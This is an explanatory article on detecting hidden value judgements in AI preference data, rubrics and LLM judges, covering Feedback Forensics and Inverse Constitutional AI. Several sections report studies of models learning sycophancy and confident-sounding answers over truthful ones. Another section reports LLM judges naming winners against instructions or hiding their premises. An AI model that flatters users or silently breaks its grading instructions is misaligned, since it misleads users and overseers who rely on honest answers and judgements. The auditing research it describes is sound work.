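# Detecting and auditing hidden value judgements in AI training and evaluation data

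## What is a hidden value judgement in AI data?

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train and rank them partly on records of choices. Someone reads two answers to the same question and marks one as better, usually without giving a reason. A hidden value judgement is an unrecorded standard that shaped these choices. It can be a moral or political commitment or a minor preference, such as a taste for bullet points, and a model can learn either kind in training.

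*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The label marks the longer answer as preferred.

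The obvious explanation for the preference is that the preferred answer is true and the other is not, since Zuma had left office in 2018. But the preferred answer is also longer, politer and more cautious, and someone who didn't know who governs South Africa could have picked it for any of those reasons. The record, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark beside one of them, and it fits all of these explanations equally well. If the other answer had been just "Cyril Ramaphosa", truth could not have explained a preference for the longer one. Collecting more pairs helps only if these features vary independently. If the true answer is always the longer one, even a thousand pairs can't show whether truth or length explains the preference.

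### How labels train and rank models

Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, especially where the aim is something like tone or harmlessness. The person or AI model that makes the choice is the annotator. The usual next step is to train a reward model, which scores responses. In the standard account that Liu and colleagues give, every response has an unobserved quality r, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

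σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses one score per response and doesn't include the reasons for the choices.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Either method also works with an AI annotator, which costs far less than a person and has its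 own leanings.

Leaderboards are built in much the same way. Two models answer the same prompt, a person or an LLM judge (a language model asked to compare or grade responses) picks the better answer, and the operators combine many such results into a ranking. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that neither a reward model nor a table of win rates shows why one text beat another. They also cite earlier studies in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. Such labels can train a model to sound confident and can raise the most confident-sounding model's rank on a leaderboard.

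### Where values enter

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | two responses, prompt)

The bar means "given". Someone supplies a prompt, one or more models usually generate the responses, and an annotator chooses between them. The annotator's judgement, in the last term, is the easiest to see, but the other terms can also carry values because they determine what the annotator judges.

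Prompts determine which subjects a dataset covers. A dataset of only travel questions contains no evidence of how its annotators would want a model to discuss abortion, even if they feel strongly about it. Some prompts come from annotators whom researchers steer. PRISM's organisers, for example, encouraged participants to raise contentious matters such as abortion and religion. Other prompts come from ordinary users. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models.

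The choice of candidate responses can also hide a value judgement, and this is easier to overlook. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one about healing taking time. If the model that drafts the candidates produces only secular replies, annotators can't choose a religious one, and the dataset won't show that anyone wanted it.

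Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a way in which the paired responses differ, so that the labels could in principle reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a difference that also predicts which response the annotators chose. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values. An auditor who finds no expressed preference therefore needs to check whether the annotators were indifferent or never had the choice.

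The second possibility is common. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to choose among responses curated to differ in values. One contrast set religious and traditional values against secular and rational ones, and another set "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, against self-expression. People in all five countries varied widely in their choices, but the 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, clustered at the secular, self-expressive end. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four model responses contained no traditional or survival answer. The exact shares depend on a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time on the curated responses and may do worse on the blander replies that models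 give by default.

Asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values" widened the range of values, which adding randomness to the sampling did not reliably do. On average, the share of candidate sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one response expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. So the models could already write such answers, and the gap came from how the researchers had asked for candidates.

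The label itself also depends on what the developers told the annotators and on whom they hired. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts two early projects. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They drafted the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels, with a soft threshold of 75%. Anthropic's researchers, training a "helpful" and "harmless" assistant, mostly let crowdworkers interpret those words "as they see fit" and did not filter the workers by agreement. The Anthropic labels therefore reflect more of the crowdworkers' own opinions than the InstructGPT labels, which were attempts to guess what the researchers thought.

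In practice the distinction is less clear. Some of InstructGPT's instructions asked annotators only to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that annotators cannot tell from this whether to apply company policy, their personal convictions or the standards of the community. Different annotators will choose differently, and their labels go into the same dataset.

Instructions also change over time. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Politico compared two sets of guidelines for the roughly 200 people who label data for Apple at a contractor's office in Barcelona. The March 2025 version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added vaccines, elections and diversity policies to a list of sensitive topics. Apple called the claim that it had shifted its approach "completely false", but did not deny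 the specific edits, and said it updates the topics regularly. Either way, anyone who pooled labels from before and after such an edit would be mixing labels made under different instructions, and could not tell from the labels alone which instructions applied.

People given identical instructions still differ in what they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and that people may want caution in safety-critical settings but dislike it in casual conversation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels may not be preferences at all.

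### Stated rules, applied rules and correlates

Suppose the instructions behind the South African pair had told annotators to pick the truthful answer, and one who could not name the president picked the answer that sounded careful. The stated rule would be truthfulness, but the applied rule would be careful phrasing. Careful answers tend to be longer, so length would be a correlate that predicted this annotator's choices without causing them. An audit can easily mistake any one of these three for another.

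Stated and applied rules differ partly because general rules leave some cases undecided. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, observes that when principles conflict or give no guidance, somebody has to add a further judgement. That judgement may be in the annotators' instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way the developers combine votes. It affects the final label, but nobody can recover it from the labels alone.

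Annotators also depart from principles that do appear to settle the case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair better fitted each of 21 principles for chatbots, such as "reject cruelty". In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, when at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, annotators still chose the other 28.9% of the time.

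That figure doesn't measure how often annotators disobeyed the principles, because the principles came from a separate project and the annotators had never been given them as rules. GPT-4o's readings of the principles also determined what counted as a departure, and GPT-4o is hardly neutral. When Buyl and colleagues tested it as an annotator on the same data, its choices contradicted its own readings less than 1% of the time. The experiment does show that a reasonable-looking list of principles can misdescribe more than a quarter of the choices it seems to settle, but it doesn't show what rule the annotators were applying.

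Auditors can make a different mistake when a feature is only correlated with what annotators are judging. In Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues later collected, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, with length held constant. The response pairs suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, and annotators seem to have marked answers down for going off topic. An auditor who looked only at the win rate would report that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, even though 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

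The correlate still matters because a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the annotators' choices, as Movva and colleagues note in a footnote. A reward model trained on these labels could penalize talk of sustainability even on questions where sustainability is very important. "Annotators dislike talk of sustainability" is probably false of the annotators but may still predict the model's behavior well, so it matters whether an audit is trying to describe the annotators or the model.

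### Answer keys and rubrics

Data can contain value judgements even when nobody has chosen between pairs of answers. In mathematics and coding, developers often replace annotators with a program that checks each answer and returns 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues note that such rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone. Choosing to reward only that notion is a value judgement. An answer key on a contested subject depends even more on its writer's values. If a test asks when a doctor may withhold a diagnosis and the key accepts only one option, any model that favours another loses the mark. The final score looks the same as a score in arithmetic, so readers cannot tell from it that the marking involved a value judgement.

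Rubrics, which list the criteria a grader should apply, are more open in one respect, because anyone can read them, but the value judgement tends to be in the weight given to each criterion. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, has its rubric writers weight each criterion from −3 to +3, where +3 means that a response without it is fundamentally flawed and +1 marks a "nice-to-have" detail. Choosing between +3 and +1 for a moral consideration is itself a moral judgement. In *ABench* (2026), a benchmark of models' values, software writes the rubrics and assigns the weights, with human spot checks. It typically gives the highest weights to adherence to "core value stances", which therefore dominate the final score.

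A total score can hide many value judgements. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examined a Korean writing rubric under which language models' essays scored 18.35 points higher than students' essays. Two formal criteria, on which scores were close to the maximum, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The readers agreed closely on the total (0.821 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on whether the Korean sounded natural (0.231). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that cultural, political or institutional biases can enter formal criteria, which people then treat as objective standards.

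A rubric can also leave out the decisive judgement. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in no more than twelve words. The rubric has four criteria, and each response meets a different two. If the two criteria that the fuller answer meets are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. It loses by the same margin if the weights are swapped. The rubric allows both weightings, so a grader who picks a winner has added a view about thoroughness and brevity that is not in the rubric.

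LLM judges routinely make hidden value judgements. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, the exact result on every criterion and told them not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted. Depending on the model, they named one anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. Models with reasoning switched on broke this rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But when OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol had to read the responses itself and the rubric did not specify the trade-off, it still left the premise behind its verdict unstated in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

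## How can auditors test for values they already suspect?

An auditor who suspects that annotators reward long answers can check without asking them for their reasons. A short program can count the words in both responses of every pair and record how often annotators preferred the longer one. If they preferred it in half the pairs, length doesn't help predict their choices. If they preferred it in 70%, their choices show a preference for longer responses, whatever their reasons.

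A program can't count politeness or confidence, so a person or a language model has to read the responses. Since about 2023, auditors have often used a language model, called the applier, to pick the response in each pair that shows the trait more. Auditors know the reason for the applier's picks, but not for the annotators' choices. The audit measures how well the two sets of choices agree over the same pairs.

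### Early studies

Much of the early work tested for one suspected preference at a time. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that, on three datasets, RLHF worked to a surprising extent by making responses longer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used human annotators to study assertiveness. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by models, and a separate group scored the same texts for overall quality. When the researchers regressed the scores on the errors, refusing to answer lowered a text's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

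They then gave the models hidden instructions to write more or less assertively. Quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In a subset that the researchers checked themselves, crowdworkers had also overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. This is a problem for auditors who would rather have people than models mark traits, because if assertive answers look truer to people, a human mark for factual correctness partly measures assertiveness.

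*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 features together instead of a single trait. Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on each feature, and the researchers fitted a model that used these comparisons to predict which response the human labeller preferred. It predicted 71.3% of unseen labels correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other features being equal, a response that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to be preferred. This feature was consistently among the most predictive, though not always the most predictive. No feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

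In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from 13 fixed features plus length. They wanted to make the reward model more robust, but the method also serves as an audit because each feature has a readable coefficient. The coefficients depended partly on which model scored the responses. With GPT-3.5, the features with the largest coefficients on HH-RLHF were helpfulness (0.246), sufficient detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187). With the smaller Flan-T5, a feature about attention to context came first at 0.420, and helpfulness dropped out of the top three. Helpfulness is a poor feature to include in such an audit anyway, because the annotators had instructions to pick the more helpful response, and a high coefficient mostly reflects that instruction.

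In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) started with seven values, in a stricter sense of the word, from the philosophy and ethics literature, including "Wisdom/Knowledge" and "Justice/Human & Animal Rights". They labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF items by hand and trained a classifier on those labels to sort three full datasets. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common category in all three, while justice and rights was the least common, at 1.76% of HH-RLHF.

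These percentages describe what the conversations are about. A conversation in which a user asks where to get a flu vaccination counts as "Information Seeking" whichever answer the annotator preferred. The classifier put 33.84% of the preferred texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones under Wisdom/Knowledge, and 1.76% of each under justice. The shares may be this similar partly because the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair usually share everything up to the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, or about a hundred words. Value Imprint can show that a dataset gives annotators few occasions to judge questions of justice, but not which way they judged them.

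### How Feedback Forensics measures a trait

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues turned the approach into an open-source toolkit, *Feedback Forensics*, published in September 2025 and since revised. It comes with 40 traits, from "uses more emojis" to "is more factually correct", which the researchers chose from earlier studies, online discussion of models' quirks and the output of automatic discovery tools. The applier, Gemini 2.5 Flash in most of their experiments, receives two responses in random order with a list of traits. For each trait, it outputs A, B, both or neither. Only an A or a B counts as a valid vote.

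The toolkit then computes three numbers for each trait. The first is coverage, which the researchers call "relevance": the share of pairs with a valid vote. The second is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of covered pairs in which the applier and the annotator picked the same response, and p_e is the share in which they would do so by luck. The third number combines the other two:

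strength = κ × coverage

If the applier gives a valid vote on 800 of 1,000 pairs, coverage is 0.8. If 480 of those votes (60%) match the human label and chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5, κ is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and strength is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. When p_e is 0.5, strength also equals the matches minus the mismatches, divided by all pairs, which here is (480 − 320) / 1,000. A strength of 0.16 therefore means that the response with more of the trait won 16 more times than it lost per 100 pairs.

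The textbook method doesn't fix p_e at 0.5 but estimates chance agreement from how often each party picks the first or second response. That estimate assumes both parties saw the responses in the same order, and here the applier saw them shuffled. In MultiPref, where 77% of the labels fall on the response stored second, the textbook method would shrink the figure for conciseness from −0.29 to −0.06.

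To see how far luck could have moved a result, the toolkit resamples the observed pairs 10,000 times, with replacement, and recomputes strength each time. The middle 95% of these values form the confidence interval, which in the worked example runs from about 0.11 to 0.21. A binomial test then gives the probability that a fair coin would match the labels at least as well. For 480 matches in 800 pairs, this is roughly one in a hundred million. A trait that covered only 80 pairs and matched 48 would also have a 60% match rate, but a coin does that well almost 5% of the time. The trait would just pass the usual 5% threshold if it were the only one tested. Testing 40 traits gives 40 chances of a lucky result, so the toolkit divides the threshold by 40 (the Bonferroni correction), and the trait fails.

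Replace the human labels with a mark on whichever response a given model wrote, and the same arithmetic describes that model's habits.

### What people rewarded on Chatbot Arena and in PRISM

Findeis and colleagues applied the 40 traits to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on visitors' votes, and to about 8,000 from PRISM. The Arena votes date from June to August 2024, so they compare models that are now old. A selection of the results:

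| Trait: the response… | Arena coverage | Arena κ | Arena strength | PRISM coverage | PRISM κ | PRISM strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| is more factually correct | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| is more polite | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
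| includes more ethical considerations | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| refuses to answer | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| is more concise | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.79 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

On Arena, factual correctness ranks below formatting and verbosity because the applier detected a difference in correctness in only 30% of pairs. When it did, voters chose the more correct answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with 62% for the better-formatted answer and 58% for the more verbose one.

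The researchers weight strength by coverage so that rare traits don't dominate. For example, "is more offensive" had the highest κ of any trait, 0.74, but it applied to only 70 of the 10,000 Arena pairs, so its strength is 0.005.

The weighting makes datasets harder to compare. By strength, formatting mattered about twice as much on Arena as in PRISM, but by κ it mattered more in PRISM. When PRISM's two responses differed in formatting, participants chose the better-formatted one 73% of the time. They seldom had that choice, because answers to PRISM's value-laden questions rarely contained headings or lists. Strength thus combines how measurable a preference is with how clearly people expressed it. Refusals had equal strength in the two datasets, even though a refusing response won about one time in eight on Arena and one time in three in PRISM.

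Politeness is a better candidate for a real difference between the two groups. It varied often enough in both datasets, but only PRISM participants tended to choose the more polite answer. They also favoured answers with more ethical considerations, while Arena voters were indifferent to these. The prompts may explain some of this, since PRISM's organisers encouraged contentious subjects, and politeness may matter more when discussing abortion than spreadsheets.

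### When traits occur together

Strength measures each trait separately, which can mislead when traits are correlated. Long answers, for example, have more room for headings and lists. Suppose that annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time and ignore formatting, and that the longer answer is also the better formatted one in 80% of pairs. The better formatted answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. That gives formatting a κ of 0.24, the same as on Arena, even though formatting didn't affect the annotators' choices.

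The remedy is to enter both traits into one regression:

P(A preferred) = σ(β₁ × length + β₂ × formatting)

Each trait takes the value +1 if response A shows more of it, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns reward scores into probabilities. The informative pairs are the 20% in which the shorter answer has the better formatting. In the example, the shorter answer wins only 30% of these pairs, as a preference for length would predict, so the fit gives length a coefficient of about 0.85 and formatting a coefficient of zero. In the real Arena data, length probably doesn't fully explain the votes, because formatting predicted them better than verbosity did in the pairs where each applied. However, the strengths of the two traits were measured separately, so they can't settle the question.

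Sharma and colleagues used a joint regression of this kind, and their finding about users' beliefs is more convincing because the same model included truthfulness. But regression has trouble separating features that are nearly the same. Two of the 23 features were matching the beliefs a user states explicitly and matching those the user only implies. The estimates for these two tended to trade off against each other, so the researchers reported their combined effect. A regression also controls only for the traits on the list. If annotators were responding to a trait that isn't on it, the regression will attribute that trait's effect to the listed traits that correlate with it.

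Some recent work on interpretable reward models gives the model named features alongside the text. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, first on the text alone and then with four added features: response length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score and the response's similarity to the prompt. AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, stayed below 0.74 with text alone and reached 0.84 for the best model with the added features.

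The gain is more useful for improving predictions than for auditing. A language model that reads the text can already detect length and refusals, so the coefficient on "length" covers only what the text representation missed. The four features had weak effects individually and mattered mainly in combination. This is plausible for refusals, since an annotator might welcome one after a request for a weapon and resent one after a request for a recipe. A method that gives each trait a single number, whether a strength or a coefficient, averages the two reactions and may make annotators seem indifferent to refusals.

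### What counts as showing the trait

Sycophancy is an example of how much an entry's wording affects what a test measures. The 2023 study counted any match with the user's beliefs, which included correctly agreeing with a user who was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) had its applier first judge whether the user's claim was valid, then place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It reports the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable; strength is calculated the same way. Community Alignment had a gap of only 1.5 percentage points, while Chatbot Arena's was 8.6 and HH-RLHF's was 10.6.

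The gap in favour of the more agreeable response varied with the type of claim. When users made valid factual claims, where rewarding agreement is reasonable, it was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 on Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 on Arena, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response (−2.3). Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. That seems fair for two of the datasets, but the moral cases on Arena largely fit the original suspicion. Unlike the 2023 regression, however, these comparisons don't control for other traits, and the more agreeable answers may also have been longer or warmer.

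The Feedback Forensics list also includes "agrees more with the user". On Arena data, this trait had a coverage of 11% and a strength of 0.04, whereas the seven-step scale found a difference in agreeableness in 48% of pairs. The samples differ, since the second study kept only conversations in which the user made a claim, and a finer scale registers smaller differences. Even so, two audits of the same leaderboard for what sounds like the same trait produced different estimates of how often it was present.

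A single audit can show that an applier interprets a trait in its own way. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one response as more verbose in 96% of the Arena pairs, but labelled one as more concise in only 47%. The two figures would match if it had treated "concise" as the opposite of "verbose". It must be applying a narrower idea of conciseness, perhaps brevity without loss of content, so the strengths of 0.16 and −0.09 don't measure the same preference in opposite directions.

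Findeis and colleagues checked Gemini's marks in two ways. First, two of the researchers marked ten traits by hand on 101 Arena pairs. On average, Gemini agreed with them 80% of the time about whether a trait applied and, where it did, 88% of the time about which response showed it more. For factual correctness the second figure was only 64%, although the two researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. These percentages come from few pairs, but they make the Arena result for factual correctness less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Second, Gemini's marks for correctness tended to go with its marks for formatting, verbosity and confidence, so the apparent reward for correctness may partly be a reward for answers that seemed thorough to Gemini.

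The other test replaced the Gemini applier with Claude Haiku 4.5 and used comparisons between models' responses instead of human votes. Among results that were significant under both appliers, 95.5% had the same sign. Individual traits could still change a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as much more polite than GPT-4o with the Gemini applier (0.47) but less polite with the Claude one (−0.22). An auditor who plans to act on one trait's number should therefore also measure it with a second applier, preferably from another company. A bootstrap interval won't reveal this problem, because resampling the pairs doesn't change how the applier judged them.

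A fixed list still lets auditors compare any number of datasets on one scale, as long as the same person or model applies the same questions to each, and this is hard to do any other way. The trait marks also don't depend on the labels, so an auditor can produce them once and compare them with labels from several groups of annotators. When Findeis and colleagues ran two automatic discovery tools separately on expert and non-expert labels for the same responses, neither tool returned any identically worded trait for both groups, so no traits could be matched directly.

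The discovery tools proposed traits that the list lacked, such as level of detail, completeness and technical complexity. These are similar to traits already on the list, but other omissions are larger. The 40 traits include emojis, rhetorical questions and mathematical notation, but none concerns religion, tradition or politics. If annotators had consistently preferred secular answers to religious ones, the audit could not have detected that preference directly. At most, it might have shown a weak, hard-to-explain preference for some listed trait that secular answers happen to share.

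## How can thousands of choices be compressed into written principles?

An auditor can show a language model choices from the data, ask which rules might explain them, and check the proposed rules against the rest of the data, without starting from a fixed list of traits. Findeis and colleagues built such a method, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), before they released Feedback Forensics. They presented ICAI at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, and several groups have since revised it.

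The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a constitution, which is a short list of principles such as "select the more polite output", and a language model follows it when comparing responses. ICAI starts from the comparisons and searches for a constitution that would lead a model to make them. Formally, the problem is to

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all constitutions c with |c| ≤ n

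Here p_o is the original labels, p_M(c) is the labels a language model M gives when it follows c, and n is the maximum number of principles. Agreement, or reconstruction accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match, and guessing would give 50%. M is the executor, which applies the whole list of principles to make one decision per pair. Findeis and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, usually with n = 5.

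### What "compression" means here

Findeis and colleagues describe the constitution as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the labels. A few principles can't reproduce every choice, and quite different lists may reproduce the choices equally well.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle sets a stricter standard. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

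L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) illustrates this with a sender, Alice, who has to transmit a set of labels. Applied to preference data, both sides already have the responses, and Alice needs one bit per label if she sends no rules. She can also send some rules first and then only enough information to correct the labels that they get wrong. The receiver ends up with every label, so nothing is lost. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) applies the same lossless standard to patterns that describe labelled data.

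ICAI's objective limits the number of principles, but it doesn't count their length or the information needed to correct the labels they get wrong. Suppose that a constitution reproduces 70% of the labels. Recording the corrections then takes about 0.88 bits per label (−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3), which is 0.12 bits less than recording each label directly at one bit. Five principles of ten words each, at an assumed eight bits per word, take 400 bits, so the constitution shortens the total description only when there are at least about 3,400 pairs. On 65 pairs, the number from which Findeis and colleagues extracted some of their constitutions, it would save about 8 bits on the labels, enough to encode a single word.

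The true reduction in length may be even smaller, because the model applying the rules can guess many labels without them. On human-labelled pairs from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, GPT-4o reproduced 72.6% of the labels without a constitution and 68.5% with an extracted one. Those constitutions may have made the labels easier to understand, but they didn't shorten the message needed to transmit them.

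Counting the length of the rules also determines how many to keep, since a longer set of rules has to shorten the description of the data by correspondingly more. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (Proença and van Leeuwen, 2019) uses this approach. Its algorithm's only setting is the set of candidate rules, and the description length determines how long the list gets. With ICAI, a person chooses the number of principles. When the ICAI researchers planted three rules in 30 synthetic pairs, agreement rose from 52% with one principle to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. ICAI's objective doesn't penalise the extra principles.

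An MDL version of ICAI would have its own difficulty, though, because counting a principle's words can miss much of its content. The phrase "select the more helpful response" is short, but most of its content comes from how the model reading it interprets "helpful".

### The five steps

Searching for rules that fit data is older than language models. Classical rule-learning programs generate candidate rules and then measure each rule's support, the fraction of data points that satisfy it. ICAI does the same with rules written in English. A classical rule is a condition on recorded attributes, such as "more than 200 words", which a program can check exactly. An English rule can express almost anything, and a non-expert can edit it, but a person or a model has to check it, and two checkers may interpret it differently.

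In ICAI's first step, generation, a language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes several rules of at most ten words each that might explain the choice. It does this with two prompts. The first is neutral, while the second tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses and requires rules that name something bad. Findeis and colleagues added the second because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule. The second prompt probably also explains principles such as "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", so an auditor shouldn't assume that the criticism in "overly" came from the annotators.

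Because the discoverer treats each pair separately, it proposes many near-duplicate rules. The second step groups the rules into clusters. An embedding model turns each rule into a vector, a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings get similar vectors. The k-means algorithm then places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing. In the third step, ICAI picks one rule at random from each cluster and drops the rest. A low k saves money because fewer rules are tested, but it can force unrelated rules into one cluster, and a good rule may then be dropped before testing.

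For the test, an applier reads each pair without its label, together with a batch of rules, and answers A, B or "None" for every rule. Coverage means the same as in Feedback Forensics, and comparing the votes with the labels gives two more numbers:

accuracy = correct / (correct + incorrect)

net score = correct − incorrect

The last step is filtering. ICAI discards rules with coverage below 10% and rules that don't help reconstruct the labels, then ranks the rest by net score and keeps the top n. Users can add a second round of clustering to remove remaining duplicates. When chance agreement is 0.5, the net score divided by the number of pairs equals a trait's strength in Feedback Forensics.

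### A small example

Suppose the discoverer has proposed three principles for six pairs: select the more detailed response, select the response that admits uncertainty, and select the more polite response. A dash means the applier found the principle irrelevant.

| Pair | Annotator chose | More detailed | Admits uncertainty | More polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | – | B |
| 2 | B | B | B | B |
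| 3 | A | A | – | – |
| 4 | A | B | A | B |
| 5 | B | B | – | A |
| 6 | B | A | B | – |
| Coverage | | 6/6 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Accuracy | | 4/6 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Net score | | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

With n = 2, the constitution consists of the uncertainty principle and the detail principle. An executor that follows the uncertainty principle wherever it applies, and the detail principle elsewhere, reproduces all six labels. An executor that always puts detail first reproduces four, and the list doesn't determine which executor is right.

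ICAI drops politeness, although it is informative. The annotator chose the less polite response in three of the four pairs where politeness differed. The rule "Select the less polite response" would have scored 2, the same as detail, but ICAI can use it only if the discoverer happened to propose it. This is a good reason to include a prompt for unflattering rules.

Duplicates are a problem for a different reason. If the discoverer had also proposed "hedges its claims", and the applier had given it the same votes as "admits uncertainty", it would have scored 3 and pushed detail off the list. The constitution would then have covered only three of the six pairs. Ranking principles by their individual scores therefore doesn't always find the best set, which is the goal of the formal problem. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) instead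 add principles one at a time, choosing each for how much it improves the majority vote of the whole set.

### Looking for biases in 13,000 choices

Findeis and colleagues used the first four steps to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and tested them on the same pairs. They then hand-picked the principles that looked like problematic biases and retested those on about 13,000 pairs (7,490 from PRISM, 5,115 from Arena and 648 from AlpacaEval). They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, throughout. Each cell below gives a principle's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets.

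| Select the response that… | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
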